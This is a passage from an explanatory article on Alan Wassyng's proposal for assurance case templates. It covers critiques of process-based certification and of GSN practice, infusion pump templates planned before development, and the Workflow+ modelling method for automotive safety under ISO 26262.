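# Assurance case templates: Alan Wassyng's proposal for planning a system's safety argument before building it

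## What an assurance case is, and what Wassyng's group found wrong with current practice

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has certain critical properties, usually that it is safe, secure or reliable enough for its intended use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. A case limited to safety is called a safety case, which is the older term. Safety cases were common in aviation, nuclear power and defence before anyone used them to certify software.

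Alan Wassyng, a software engineering researcher at McMaster University in Canada, and several colleagues have proposed that engineers write almost all of this argument before they develop a product, as a template for a family of similar products. They proposed this because they were dissatisfied with the standards that regulators use to certify software and with the assurance cases that manufacturers had begun to submit.

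Wassyng came to the subject through nuclear power. He studied applied mathematics in Johannesburg and consulted for the utility Ontario Hydro and its successor from 1989 to 2002, according to McMaster University. The utility had built Canada's first software-controlled reactor shutdown system for its Darlington station, and in 1988 the regulator was struggling to decide whether to license it. On the advice of the software engineer David Parnas, the regulator asked for mathematical proof that the code met its requirements. Wassyng led one of the teams that turned the code into function tables for that proof, according to *Alan Wassyng*, a short biography on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website.

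Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) report in *On Software Certification* that the original licensing effort ended with more than twenty large binders of proofs, a licence, and an order to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it more easily. Licensing the redesigned system went much more smoothly. They give much of the credit to the utility's decision to ask the regulator in advance to comment on the documents the utility would deliver. That arrangement partly resembles an assurance case template.

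Wassyng helped found the Software Certification Consortium in 2007 and has chaired its steering committee ever since. In 2009 he founded the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert) with Tom Maibaum and Mark Lawford, and he was its first director. He has also consulted for the NRC and worked with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The template's first main application was to infusion pumps, because the FDA was having trouble with them.

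### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Most people who draw assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly developed it there. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, now maintains it. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six principal elements. The table applies them to an invented product, a motorised garage door.

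| Element | What it holds | In the garage door case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim or sub-claim | G1: The door does not injure anyone in its path. G2: If someone breaks a light beam while the motor is closing the door, the motor reverses. G3: If the closing door meets more than a set resistance, the motor reverses. |
| Strategy | How the sub-claims relate to their parent | Argue over the two protections, one before contact and one on contact |
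| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of the beam trials (for G2); force-gauge readings (for G3) |
| Context | Scope or background | A household garage, with the door fitted as the manual instructs |
| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Owners keep the beam connected |
| Justification | A reason for a choice | Either protection may fail, so the design has both |

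G1 is at the top of the diagram. Lines with solid arrowheads run down from it through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its evidence. Lines with hollow arrowheads lead to the context, assumption and justification. A reviewer reads downward, asking at each claim why anyone should believe it, until the answer is a test report or other evidence.

### Good processes and good products

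Most software standards instead set out the steps a developer should follow, such as writing requirements, reviewing the design and planning the tests, and an assessor checks that the developer followed them. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng and colleagues contrast this with how regulators treat baby walkers. A US standard for walkers prescribes physical tests, including one that measures the force needed to tip the walker when it stops against an obstacle, and nobody inspects the manufacturer's development process. Regulators approve pacemakers, whose failure can kill, largely through generic standards for how to develop software.

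The group objects that a good process gives only a statistical guarantee across all products and can't show that a particular one is safe. Suppose 95 of every 100 products built by some process are safe. A regulator could expect the next one to be safe, but couldn't tell whether it was one of the 95 or one of the five. The group adds that the evidence behind real process requirements is mostly anecdotal, so nobody knows the actual percentage. It compares certification on this basis to a murder trial that rests on circumstantial evidence alone.

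In *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (2011), Bender, Maibaum and colleagues made the comparison more exact by distinguishing three kinds of evidence. They call the code, specifications and requirements under evaluation immediate evidence. Direct evidence, such as test results, proofs and hazard analyses, reports properties of these items. Indirect evidence concerns the circumstances of development, such as staff qualifications and the process followed. The researchers think standards rely too heavily on indirect evidence, but they would not discard it.

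The group acknowledges that certifiers focus on the development process because it is much easier to evaluate than the software itself. Engineers have no agreed measures of software dependability, and they cannot test a program completely. They also cannot interpolate between tests as they would for a beam, which will hold nine tonnes if it holds ten, because a program that handles an input of ten may still crash on nine.

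*Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* (Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, 2015) lists seven faults in standards, the first being their focus on process. Standards also reflect the best practice of the time they were written, and may later keep developers from adopting something better. Many run to hundreds of pages, use the same term in different senses, and give little reason for any particular clause. They encourage people to tick off tasks without asking how well they were done, and offer little technical guidance on design. Manufacturers who are unsure what an assessor wants produce too many documents. Small companies often cannot afford to meet requirements such as independent teams.

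Several of these faults have a common source. In the book chapter *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues argue that most standards lack two essentials: they do not identify the evidence a developer must produce, and they give no acceptance criteria, which state what must be true of that evidence before it counts.

The chapter also gives a counterexample from civil aviation. The software standard DO-178B and its successor DO-178C require a form of test coverage called Modified Condition/Decision Coverage. If a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the operator has pressed a button, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and two with just one of them false. Unlike an instruction to "test the software", which constrains only what people do,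 this requirement also constrains the result. Wassyng and his co-authors suspect that this may not have been intentional. With such a requirement, they argue, developers know in advance how an assessor will judge their work, and different assessors are more likely to agree.

Aviation also poses a problem for the group's argument. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software and no explicit rationale for its methods, yet nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software. Investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, which fall outside the standard. A standard can evidently work without a written argument, though Rushby suggests that a sound argument may have informed the committee's deliberations, and he doubts how far the good record applies to new kinds of system. The statistical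 point still holds, because the record is of other products, but it matters less where new products closely resemble old ones.

### One-off cases

The McMaster group liked that assurance cases begin with claims about the product, but had doubts about them from the start. In a 2010 conference talk, *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues compared them with civil engineering. The Canadian code for concrete buildings sets a minimum strength for the concrete in thin shells, 20 megapascals after 28 days, and specifies how to calculate the load on a footing, so an inspector can check compliance objectively.

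The speakers borrowed a distinction from Walter Vincenti's work on the history of engineering. In normal design, engineers know at the outset how a device works and which methods suit it, while in radical design they lack some of that knowledge. The speakers said software engineers had avoided building a culture of normal design, and that safety cases were helping them keep avoiding it, since every manufacturer could choose its own argument and evidence. A regulator who receives hundreds of one-off cases has little chance to learn what a bad one looks like. In their slides, the speakers also asked how to judge whether a safety case's argument is sound, and found very few tools for doing so. They mentioned templates only in a parenthesis, as something that "may help – but probably not enough".

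Wassyng, Maibaum, Lawford and Hans Bherer developed the talk's theme in a 2011 paper, *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* Their answer was a qualified no, because they thought the method useful for software but wanted it tailored to particular domains, with prescribed methods of analysis like those in older branches of engineering. By 2015 the group was citing this paper for both the objection to one-off structures and the template as a remedy.

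Defenders of safety cases see the freedom as a merit. In their talk, Maibaum and his co-speakers quoted Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop of the British consultancy Adelard, who argued that prescriptive rules entrench past practice and may lead people to treat safety as the regulator's responsibility. The speakers saw some merit in the point about responsibility but found the rest unconvincing, since civil engineers update their codes often. Rushby also considers it an advantage that a developer can fit an assurance case to the circumstances of one system. The case for prescriptive rules depends largely on how similar the systems are. One code can cover concrete buildings because they share a material and its physics, but software products share nothing comparable except within fairly narrow families.

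### Cases written too late

The objection that developers write their assurance cases after the design is finished is prominent in the 2015 article and the book chapter, but absent from the 2010 slides. Engineers have to design safety into a system from the start, and a case begun that late cannot guide the design. It also costs more, because the company repeats planning it has already done. Manufacturers told the group that they regarded the case as a necessary evil for convincing a certifier.

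Writing the assurance case late also affects the evidence. In the cases the group had seen, developers presented evidence and then discussed why it was good enough, and Wassyng and colleagues knew of no attempt to set acceptance criteria. If the garage door's engineers measure the closing force before choosing the acceptable limit, they are unlikely to choose a limit that their own door fails.

Outsiders cannot check how common these problems are. The group's account of current practice rests on proprietary industrial cases and on what colleagues reported about others. Both the article and the chapter admit that the group cannot cite these cases, and the chapter adds that the group cannot show extracts. The account is therefore expert testimony from people who had good access and also had a remedy to propose. Some public evidence supports it. The 2015 article cites other researchers who had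 also noticed that assurance cases were written late. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that its safety case was worthless, though one bad case is weak evidence about the rest.

### Claims without the reasoning that joins them

The objection that Wassyng and colleagues rank as most important in the 2015 article is that a GSN diagram shows how the author divided a claim into sub-claims, but need not give any reason to think that the sub-claims together establish the claim. This objection does not depend on confidential material.

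In the garage door example, springs carry most of the door's weight, and if one snaps, the door can drop no matter what the motor does. So even if G2 and G3 are both true, with excellent evidence for each, G1 can still be false. The strategy, "argue over the two protections", doesn't reveal this gap. If the author had been required to explain why two protections are enough, they would have had to write something like "every dangerous movement of the door comes from the motor", and a reviewer who knows garage doors would have seen that this is false.

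The article makes the same point with the example diagram from the 2011 edition of the GSN standard. One claim in the diagram splits into two without a strategy, and where a strategy does appear, it restates what the arrows already show. The authors propose a new element, marked R for reasoning, to hold a bottom-up argument that the parent claim follows from its sub-claims. They stress that the flaw lies in current practice, and that early work on GSN recognised the need for such an argument.

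The book chapter reports that researchers do not agree on what should go into the R element. Some think a separate argument at each division of a claim is enough. Others reply that safety is a property of the whole system, so step-by-step arguments miss behaviour that emerges only when the parts interact. The chapter draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose scheme attaches a degree of uncertainty to every part of an argument. Rushby regards Toulmin's influence on the field as unfortunate because Toulmin's approach gives up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that makes logic checkable. However, Rushby offers no generally accepted method for arguments that fall short of proof. According to the chapter, any explicit argument would be a huge improvement on none.

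Current GSN guidance asks for some of the reasoning that Wassyng's group wants. Under the 2021 standard, a strategy should explain how the sub-claims support the parent. The guidance warns against "leaps of faith", and the new edition adds a notation for separate arguments about confidence and another for recording challenges. But strategies remain optional. An author can assert that G2 and G3 are sufficient to support G1 just by drawing arrows from G1 to each of them, and SCSC leaves it to the reader to decide whether they are. Its example strategies are short labels, such as "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards". An author can therefore comply with the standard and still leave out the reasoning. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of GSN cases, even includes a contrary rule that a strategy "should only summarize the argument approach".

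## Infusion pumps: an assurance case planned before the product

An infusion pump delivers a fluid, such as insulin, a painkiller or liquid food, into a patient's body at a programmed rate. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including numerous injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in that period, 14 of them in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) links many of the events to poor design and engineering, and notes that they occurred across manufacturers and pump types. In one case a software fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register one keystroke as several, so that a single zero became a double zero. Other reports described confusing screens, including some that left it unclear whether to enter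 a weight in pounds or kilograms.

The FDA conceded that dealing with failures individually had not been enough. In April 2010 it began recommending that manufacturers submit an assurance case with each new pump. The final version of this guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), is not binding. It advises manufacturers to develop the case in parallel with the device, partly because fixing a finished design that turns out to be unsafe may cost more.

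The agency also ran a pilot with 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, assurance cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn submissions, but manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, and review time did not change significantly. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, had expected reviewers to work faster with an assurance case as a guide. The pilot's results concern approvals and don't measure whether the pumps became safer.

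Wassyng's group wanted to start earlier than the FDA did, with a case that existed before anyone designed the pump.

### Deriving a template from two products

Wassyng and colleagues explain the template with a thought experiment. A company has developed an insulin pump and written a good assurance case for it. It then develops a pump for painkillers and writes a second case that differs from the first only where necessary. Some claims and evidence are new, others have been removed, and some evidence has the same place in the structure but different content.

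Wassyng (2015) reduces these three kinds of change to two in his slides, *A Template for an Assurance Case*. If the company had developed the painkiller pump first, every addition would have been a removal, so the distinction between them depends only on the order of the products. Someone planning for both pumps from the outset has to allow for evidence whose content varies and for branches of the argument that only some products need. An assurance case template is a single structure that allows for both.

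The group illustrates the optional branches with insulin pumps:

- Some pumps have a light for reading the screen in the dark. The light uses battery power, among other effects, so the template has a branch for it, and the developer of a pump without a light leaves that branch out.
- Every pump needs a connector for its infusion set, the tubing that carries the insulin. Some use a standard Luer connector and some do not, and each type has its own advantages and dangers. The developer keeps exactly one of the connector branches.
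- Some pumps receive glucose readings directly from a meter, some have the user type them in, and some allow both. The developer keeps one or more of these branches.

If a pump has both modes in the glucose example, the developer has to complete both branches of the argument, even though in ordinary logic "A or B" is true as soon as A is true. The modes have different hazards (typing is probably less exposed to security problems), and the patient may use either. Wassyng and colleagues point out that the second mode is there for convenience, not as a backup. They expect no real problem in writing arguments with optional branches, but they don't give any rules for doing it.

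They also thought that GSN had no way to draw "one or more", so they added their own label, "at least 1". The gap, if there was one, was small. Weinstock and Goodenough had used the same label in a GSN diagram in 2009, and *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2013) describes GSN's option symbol as a choice of *k* out of *m* branches, where *k* is at least one.

### What an evidence node holds

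Because the template is written before the product exists, each evidence node describes the evidence that the developer must produce and states the acceptance criteria for it. During instantiation, the developer adds the actual evidence, such as test results, and checks it against the criteria.

The FDA's advice on static analysis, the automatic examination of code without running it, shows what such a node might contain. Some patients had died because of buffer overflows, in which a pump's software wrote data beyond the memory reserved for it, although commercial tools easily detect such errors. Wassyng and colleagues restate the advice as an assurance case. The claim is that the software is free from common runtime errors, the argument is that static analysis found no unresolved anomalies, and the evidence is the results of the analysis. In a template, the node would require static analysis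 of all the pump's software, and the criterion would be that no anomaly remains unresolved. A manufacturer could still choose a programming language and compiler that make such errors less likely, and cite that choice as further support.

The group wants the nodes to be specific. Developers often cite a whole document as evidence, which leaves the reviewer to find the relevant part. An author who plans the evidence in advance can ask for the specific item needed. The node's description may also list alternatives or require several items for one claim.

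### Templates and patterns

GSN already had a similar idea in the safety case pattern, which Tim Kelly had defined as a reusable structure of argument that an author adapts to a particular system. In the book chapter, Wassyng and colleagues expect readers to think that a template is just a pattern, but they believe the two differ in completeness. A developer uses a pattern inside a larger assurance case, while a template is the whole case, from the top claim down to a description of every piece of evidence.

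The difference between a pattern and a template looks like one of degree. A pattern would be a template if its top claim covered the entire pump and all its branches ended in evidence. In the 2015 article, the group had called the template an extension of patterns and an "almost complete" assurance case. Weinstock and Goodenough had used "template" to define Kelly's patterns. They had also proposed that someone publish a series of complete "archetypes" for different kinds of medical device, which the FDA could approve. SCSC's *GSNv2 to v3 changes* (2021) uses "template" in another sense, for a special pattern that saves an author from drawing the same fragment many times.

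Acceptance criteria do not mark a sharp boundary either. Weinstock and Goodenough's archetype for testing a pump's user interface requires test results showing a low rate of user error. It also includes claims that the test users were typical of the intended users, that their training was no more recent or extensive than real users' would be, and that the data collectors were unlikely to help them. Weinstock and Goodenough wrote these conditions on the evidence before any test.

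The McMaster group added a requirement to set such conditions for all of a product's evidence before development begins. The group took the idea of using an assurance case to guide development from John Knight and his colleagues, whose "assurance based development" (2007) has engineers build a system and its case together. The FDA's guidance also cites Knight's work. According to Wassyng and colleagues, Knight's group used patterns suited to the purpose at hand and did not promote acceptance criteria.

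A complete template still has practical value. A developer who assembles a case from patterns has to show that together they are enough to establish the pump's safety. A template writer can show this once for the whole product family, but only by writing out the argument.

### The top-level claims

The group published the top of its template twice, and changed two of the five claims in between.

| Claim | 2015 article | 2016 chapter |
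|---|---|---|
| G1 | The device adequately does its intended job, with tolerable risk of adverse effects, in its intended environment | Same |
| G2 | The requirements are correct and cover safety, security and the needs of operators | Same |
| G3 | The implementation adequately complies with the requirements and adds no unmitigated hazards | Same |
| G4 | The system is robust to changes that one could reasonably anticipate, and maintainable without loss of safety, security or reliability | The system is maintainable without loss of safety, security or reliability |
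| G5 | The system stays safe when hardware malfunctions | Operation will stay within the defined assumptions |

G1 covers more than safety because users often work around a device's protections when it doesn't do what they need. Wassyng and colleagues mention discussions of radiation machines whose operators removed a protective cone because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. An analyst might well have thought this too unlikely to plan for.

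The other four claims, G2 to G5, support G1. The group places its new reasoning node, R1, beside the strategy. In both publications, R1 contains only a placeholder for an argument that G1 follows from G2 to G5. The 2015 article cites lack of space, but the longer chapter doesn't supply the argument either. This is the most important step in the template, and the group had criticised others for leaving out such arguments.

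The changes to G4 and G5 show why this matters. According to the chapter, G2 to G5 should not have to change from one product to another. Revising them doesn't strictly refute that claim, which is about different products, but the revision removed hardware failure from the top level without explaining where it had gone. It may now belong under G2, if correct requirements must specify what the pump does when a part fails. Writing out R1 would have required settling that question. The new version resembles four conditions in *Acceptance Criteria for Systems Supported by an Assurance Case*, a July 2015 talk by Paul Joannou, who co-wrote the chapter but not the article: the claims are correct and complete, the implementation is consistent with them, people operate and maintain the system as the designers assumed, and all this remains true for the system's lifetime.

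### Moving hazards lower down

Most of the assurance cases the group had seen began with a list of hazards and argued that the developer had dealt with each one. The FDA recommends something similar. In its guidance, it names four system hazards (delivery errors, incorrect therapy, contamination and traumatic injury) and asks manufacturers to show that they have addressed the causes.

Wassyng and colleagues object to basing the whole case on a list of hazards, because nobody can prove a hazard analysis complete. If the list omits a hazard, the case has nothing else to protect the patient from it. The list also keeps changing, because new hazards appear as the design develops and a fix for one hazard may create another. Hazards also differ between products, whereas a template's author wants the upper levels to stay the same. The group borrows here from David Parnas's principle of "information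 hiding", under which programmers confine the details most likely to change to one part of a program. It admits it has found nothing as effective for assurance cases.

The group therefore puts the system hazard analysis under G2, as one of several supports for safety. G3 covers hazards that arise during implementation. This gives the developer more than one way to catch a hazard that the analysis missed, but completeness is still a problem because G3 requires that there be no unmitigated hazards, known or unknown.

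Starting from requirements can obscure the hazards behind them, as Weinstock and Goodenough show with a battery alarm. Suppose the alarm must sound between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Tests on old and new batteries can establish that it does, but not that ten minutes is long enough for someone to hear it and reach the patient. To judge that, a reviewer has to know which hazard the requirement was meant to control. The McMaster structure can preserve the link between requirement and hazard if whoever fills in the branch under G2 records it.

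### Confidence and acceptance criteria

Wassyng and colleagues follow Toulmin in treating an argument's premises and rules as uncertain, which makes its conclusion uncertain too. A regulator therefore needs to know how much confidence to have in the top claim.

The group distinguishes confidence in the argument from confidence that comes from the evidence. For example, confidence in the claim that a system's behavior adequately matches its documented requirements depends on how much of the program the tests covered, how many tests still failed at installation, whether anyone verified the program mathematically, and what discrepancies remained. The group says there is no generally accepted way to turn such judgements into confidence in the top claim.

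An example with made-up numbers shows part of the difficulty. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of G2 to G5, and the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 81%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The reviewer must also allow for G1 being false even if all four are true, and with R1 unwritten, there is little basis for judging how likely that is.

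Acceptance criteria reduce uncertainty about evidence. If experts agree on them beforehand, a reviewer doesn't have to decide from scratch whether each test report is good enough. In his 2015 slides, Wassyng asked whether a case with such criteria still needs a separate confidence case.

I think the answer has to be that it does, though a shorter one.

A confidence case would contain conditions like those in the user-interface archetype, which are easy to rewrite as acceptance criteria. But the FDA wants a confidence case chiefly to show that the hazard analysis is complete, and checking individual pieces of evidence cannot show that. Someone also has to justify the criteria. Joannou reports that the Canadian nuclear industry has used agreed criteria for safety-critical software since 1990 and found them practical and effective, but he still lists their scientific basis as a research challenge.

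### A template in place of a standard

Once the group had a template to guide development, it proposed using one as a standard. Manufacturers, academics and regulators would write it together, as they write standards now, and every developer of a product in the family would fill in the latest approved version. The group later learned that Knight had outlined a similar replacement for the aviation standard DO-178B in a 2008 talk.

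Wassyng and colleagues expect several benefits from a template. A regulator such as the FDA, which evaluates thousands of submissions a year, would learn to recognise flaws in a familiar structure. People skilled in argument are scarce, but a few could serve a whole industry. Manufacturers would have a public example of a good assurance case. The template might also stay current longer than a process standard, because methods change faster than the evidence needed to show that a pump is safe. Small companies would get clearer directions, though they might need better-trained staff to follow them.

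The McMaster group concedes that any template makes it tempting to fill in the blanks without thinking. It therefore words the claims and criteria so that developers must explain why their evidence is sufficient. That may work on developers, but reviewers face the same temptation. Weinstock and Goodenough see an advantage in reusable arguments because a reviewer can concentrate on the evidence without necessarily examining the whole argument again. A flaw in the argument could then pass unnoticed into every pump on the market. The McMaster group responds that a shared template also lets the community correct a flaw once for everyone.

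A template will have omissions too. A manufacturer that invents a new connector can add a branch to the template, mark it as new and document the departure, as it would with any other standard. The written reasoning should then help a reviewer judge whether the top claim still holds. Wassyng and colleagues suspect that a change in evidence will usually affect only the nearby argument, but they consider changes to claims riskier, because nobody knows whether engineers can re-establish safety piece by piece. They also say they still need a way to recognise gaps in a template that its writers did not foresee.

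Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had raised the problem of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Wassyng and colleagues reply that fixing the claims and criteria before development should help. This prevents a developer from choosing a criterion that its results already meet, but the developer can still read ambiguous results favourably. Manufacturers who help write the template also have an interest in criteria that their own products can satisfy.

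The authors say that the current template does not yet work for systems assembled from other systems, and that engineers in general do not assure such systems adequately. This limitation may affect pumps, since the FDA counts any device or network connected to a pump as part of the infusion pump system.

### How far the idea got

The group does not appear to have published a complete pump template. Chen, Lawford and colleagues proposed a certification process for insulin pumps in 2013 but, according to the 2015 article, described a template only briefly. Mischa Geven, a co-author of that article, was then developing a template for a generic insulin pump as a master's thesis, but the thesis does not seem to have been published. In the chapter, Wassyng and colleagues speak of "preliminary results" for pumps and say they have no proof yet that one structure can serve a whole product family.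 They published the top level and the three examples of optional branches, but no worked set of evidence nodes and criteria.

No regulator seems to have adopted the proposal. The FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse high-level structures from earlier cases, but says that each newly developed device should have its own case, and it prescribes no format. Richard Chapman of the FDA presented the guidance to Wassyng's Software Certification Consortium in May 2015. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) shows that the agency leaves it to manufacturers to identify the evidence they rely on. The agency is more specific in places. For instance, a manufacturer that finds an off-by-one error in one array should provide evidence that it checked all the others.

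Industry came closer when the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which publishes standards for medical devices, issued a technical report on assurance cases that includes an infusion pump template from the manufacturers' trade group AdvaMed. The template is in an informative annex of AAMI (2015), so it offers guidance that manufacturers don't have to follow. The current edition, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (AAMI, 2019), explains how to complete a case for the FDA and works through a hypothetical device. According to Weinstock and Goodenough, AdvaMed had been interested in assurance cases since late 2006, so McMaster may not have influenced its template.

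Wassyng's later medical work has instead examined how assurance cases connect to each other. Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues (2023) used two separate assurance cases for a focused ultrasound system and defined the boundaries and dependencies between them. de Moraes Machado, Lawford and colleagues (2025) then proposed a method for tracing the links between such cases.

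## Workflow+: the template as a model that generates the assurance case

The pump template was a diagram with prose in its boxes, so only a person could check whether a finished product met it. Car makers would have to repeat that check constantly, because they usually build next year's car by modifying this year's, and a small modification can invalidate evidence in a distant part of the assurance case. In 2019 Wassyng and his colleagues published a method, which they call Workflow+, for writing the template as a model that software can search and partly check. They have developed it with General Motors, according to *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (2024), a talk by Annable, Lawford and colleagues.

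### Safety as conformance to a plan

Diskin, Annable and colleagues (2019), in *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance*, start from a definition. A system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment if the manufacturer has defined its safety engineering process acceptably well for systems of that kind, and has executed it acceptably well for this one. Three models turn the definition into something an assessor can check:

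- The normative model combines the relevant standards, regulations, company manuals and expert opinion.
- The metamodel is the manufacturer's own plan. It must refine the normative model, which means adding detail without breaking its rules. (The paper leaves the exact definition of refinement to future work.)
- The instance records what the engineers did for one product, and it must conform to the metamodel.

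The metamodel contains constraints, rules that every instance must satisfy. Its creators derive claims from these constraints one step at a time, up to the top claim that the system is safe. A step is sound if every instance that satisfies the constraints so far also satisfies the new claim. If all the steps are sound, any instance that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the top claim, so nobody has to construct a new argument for each product.

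This definition is surprising from a group that had spent a decade objecting to certification by process. Annable (2020), in *A Model-Based Approach to Formal Assurance Cases*, explains how it accommodates evidence about the product: if a system must have some property, the metamodel includes a step that checks for the property and a rule that the check must succeed. That answers the complaint that assessors look only at what people did, but not the group's statistical objection, because confidence in the process still comes from experience with similar systems. Diskin and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that engineers have traditionally managed the uncertainty by changing designs slowly, which is difficult with self-driving cars.

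### Rating one hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to rate hazardous events, each of which combines a hazard with a driving situation. Engineers rate the severity of the possible harm, the exposure (how likely the situation is) and the controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding.

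Annable, Bayzat and colleagues, in *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, model this procedure in four steps. The table below applies them to an invented example in which an emergency braking system brakes for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

| Step | Rule in the metamodel, written before development | Entry in the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Rate severity | Each event has exactly one rating, and a reviewer has marked it valid | S3, life-threatening or fatal; valid |
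| Rate controllability | The same | C3, difficult to control; valid |
| Rate exposure | Each driving situation has one rating, and a reviewer has marked it valid | E4, high probability; valid |
| Look up the ASIL | Software reads the level from the standard's table | D |

The "plus" in Workflow+ refers to links between a step's output and its input. For example, a severity rating stays attached to the event that the engineers rated, so software can use either one to find the other. Experts can certify the software once instead of reviewing every look-up.

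The metamodel's creators derive the claim "severity is correct" from the rules that a severity rating exists and that a reviewer has accepted it. They derive similar claims for the other ratings and combine them all into a claim that the ASIL is correct. They do this before anyone designs the car. When the engineers fill in the instance, software checks the rules, and if the rules hold, the claims hold too.

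The generated argument depends on the quality of the reviews. Suppose an engineer had rated the severity S2. The table would give ASIL C, so the manufacturer would develop the brakes to a lower standard. The software would report no error, because there would still be exactly one severity rating. Only the reviewer could catch the mistake, and if the reviewer missed it, the model would still generate the claim that the severity was correct.

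Diskin and colleagues respond that the criteria for passing a review should be strict. Annable's example uses safety goals, the top-level requirements a manufacturer sets to control hazards. Software can check that every hazard has at least one goal and every goal at least one hazard. A reviewer then checks that a goal's description is detailed enough to determine its scope and effect, explains why and how the goal mitigates the hazard, covers any previous use of the goal for that hazard, and cites enough references. These acceptance criteria are more concrete than anything the group published for pumps, but they mostly concern what the documents contain. A clearly written and well-referenced goal could meet them even if its reasoning were wrong.

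Annable also suggests arranging templates in layers. A general metamodel of ISO 26262 could be refined into one for adaptive cruise control, and then into one for a particular vehicle platform. These refinements would serve the same purpose as the optional branches in the pump template.

### The case against GSN

Diskin and colleagues tried the framework on the example diagram in the GSN standard, which the group had already criticised in its 2015 article. The diagram presents an argument that a control system with three known hazards is safe. They worked out which analysis produced each fact in the diagram and which later work used it. They then rebuilt the case in Workflow+ and compared the two arguments.

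They found that one assumption, that engineers have identified all the hazards, was in the wrong place. The diagram attaches it below the claim that engineers have dealt with every *identified* hazard, but that claim doesn't depend on it. The assumption belongs one level higher, where the argument moves from that claim to the safety of the whole system. By the researchers' count, the error had gone unnoticed for eight years.

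They also objected to the diagram's two parallel branches. One supports the claim that engineers have dealt with the hazards, and the other that they developed the protection systems with appropriate rigour, although the hazard branch relies on those same systems. Finally, a single evidence node holds the fault tree analyses (which work back from a failure to its possible causes) for two different hazards. If engineers did one analysis well and the other badly, the diagram couldn't show it.

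The paper concludes that GSN "does not fulfil its promises" and that GSN safety cases "fake logical inference", but its evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers accept that the diagram was mainly meant to demonstrate GSN's symbols, and they correct the misplaced assumption while still using GSN. A defender of GSN could also reject the complaint about parallel branches, since two claims can jointly support a third even if the work behind one used results from the other. However, the diagram does hide the fact that a badly developed protection system would undermine both branches at once.

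The paper also weakens the contrast by admitting that most of the derivations in Workflow+ are trivial as pure logic. If a hazard is anything that can make a system unsafe, then a system protected against all hazards is safe by definition. The important question is whether the planned analysis will find the hazards, and the researchers say that the Workflow+ formalism does not address this. Experts have to justify each step of the process, just as a careful GSN author would. The later paper on autonomous vehicles is less cautious and says that derived claims need no strategy because they rest on logical composition alone. But the claim "severity is correct" does not follow logically from "a reviewer accepted the severity rating".

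GSN diagrams can also have an underlying model. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* maps GSN onto the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an Object Management Group standard, so that software can translate between the two. *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering*, by Yan, Foster and Habli, reviews methods for building safety cases from system models. Diskin and colleagues summarise Workflow+ as GSN with the data flow, constraints and conformance checks made explicit, which is a fairer description than their verdict.

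The McMaster group has not abandoned GSN. The autonomous vehicles paper calls it intuitive and says it seems to help people ask critical questions. Chiang's *Creating An Editor For The Implementation of WorkFlow+* (2021) lists a GSN-style view of the model among the editor's requirements.

### Tracing a change

The strongest argument for Workflow+ is that software can trace the effects of a design change. If next year's emergency braking system brakes harder, software can follow the links from the changed description to the hazards, then to the hazardous events, their severity ratings, the ASILs and the claims that depend on them. In a GSN diagram, the lines connect claims only to their own support and context, so following them won't reveal an affected claim on another branch.

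The group's early tools tended to report too many effects, which wastes engineers' time, though missing one would be dangerous. In *Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models*, Paige, Polack and colleagues (2022) say that the analysis was coarse and could, in the worst case, flag a very large part of an assurance case. They propose giving each process a contract that states what must be true before it starts and when it is complete. For example, reviewers could not begin to judge whether the list of hazards was complete until they had approved each hazard on it. More precise dependencies might let the tool flag less, but the researchers had not yet tested this.

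*Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable et al., 2024) then showed how engineers can use the links to trace the safety effects of a change. The aim is to assure a modified vehicle without starting again. The method depends on someone having modelled the relevant links, and some may be missing if two features interact in a way nobody foresaw.

Over-the-air updates make this kind of analysis more urgent. According to the 2024 talk, each update creates a new variant of the car, and no technician is present to check the vehicle beforehand or restore the old software if something goes wrong.

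### Moving system detail into the evidence

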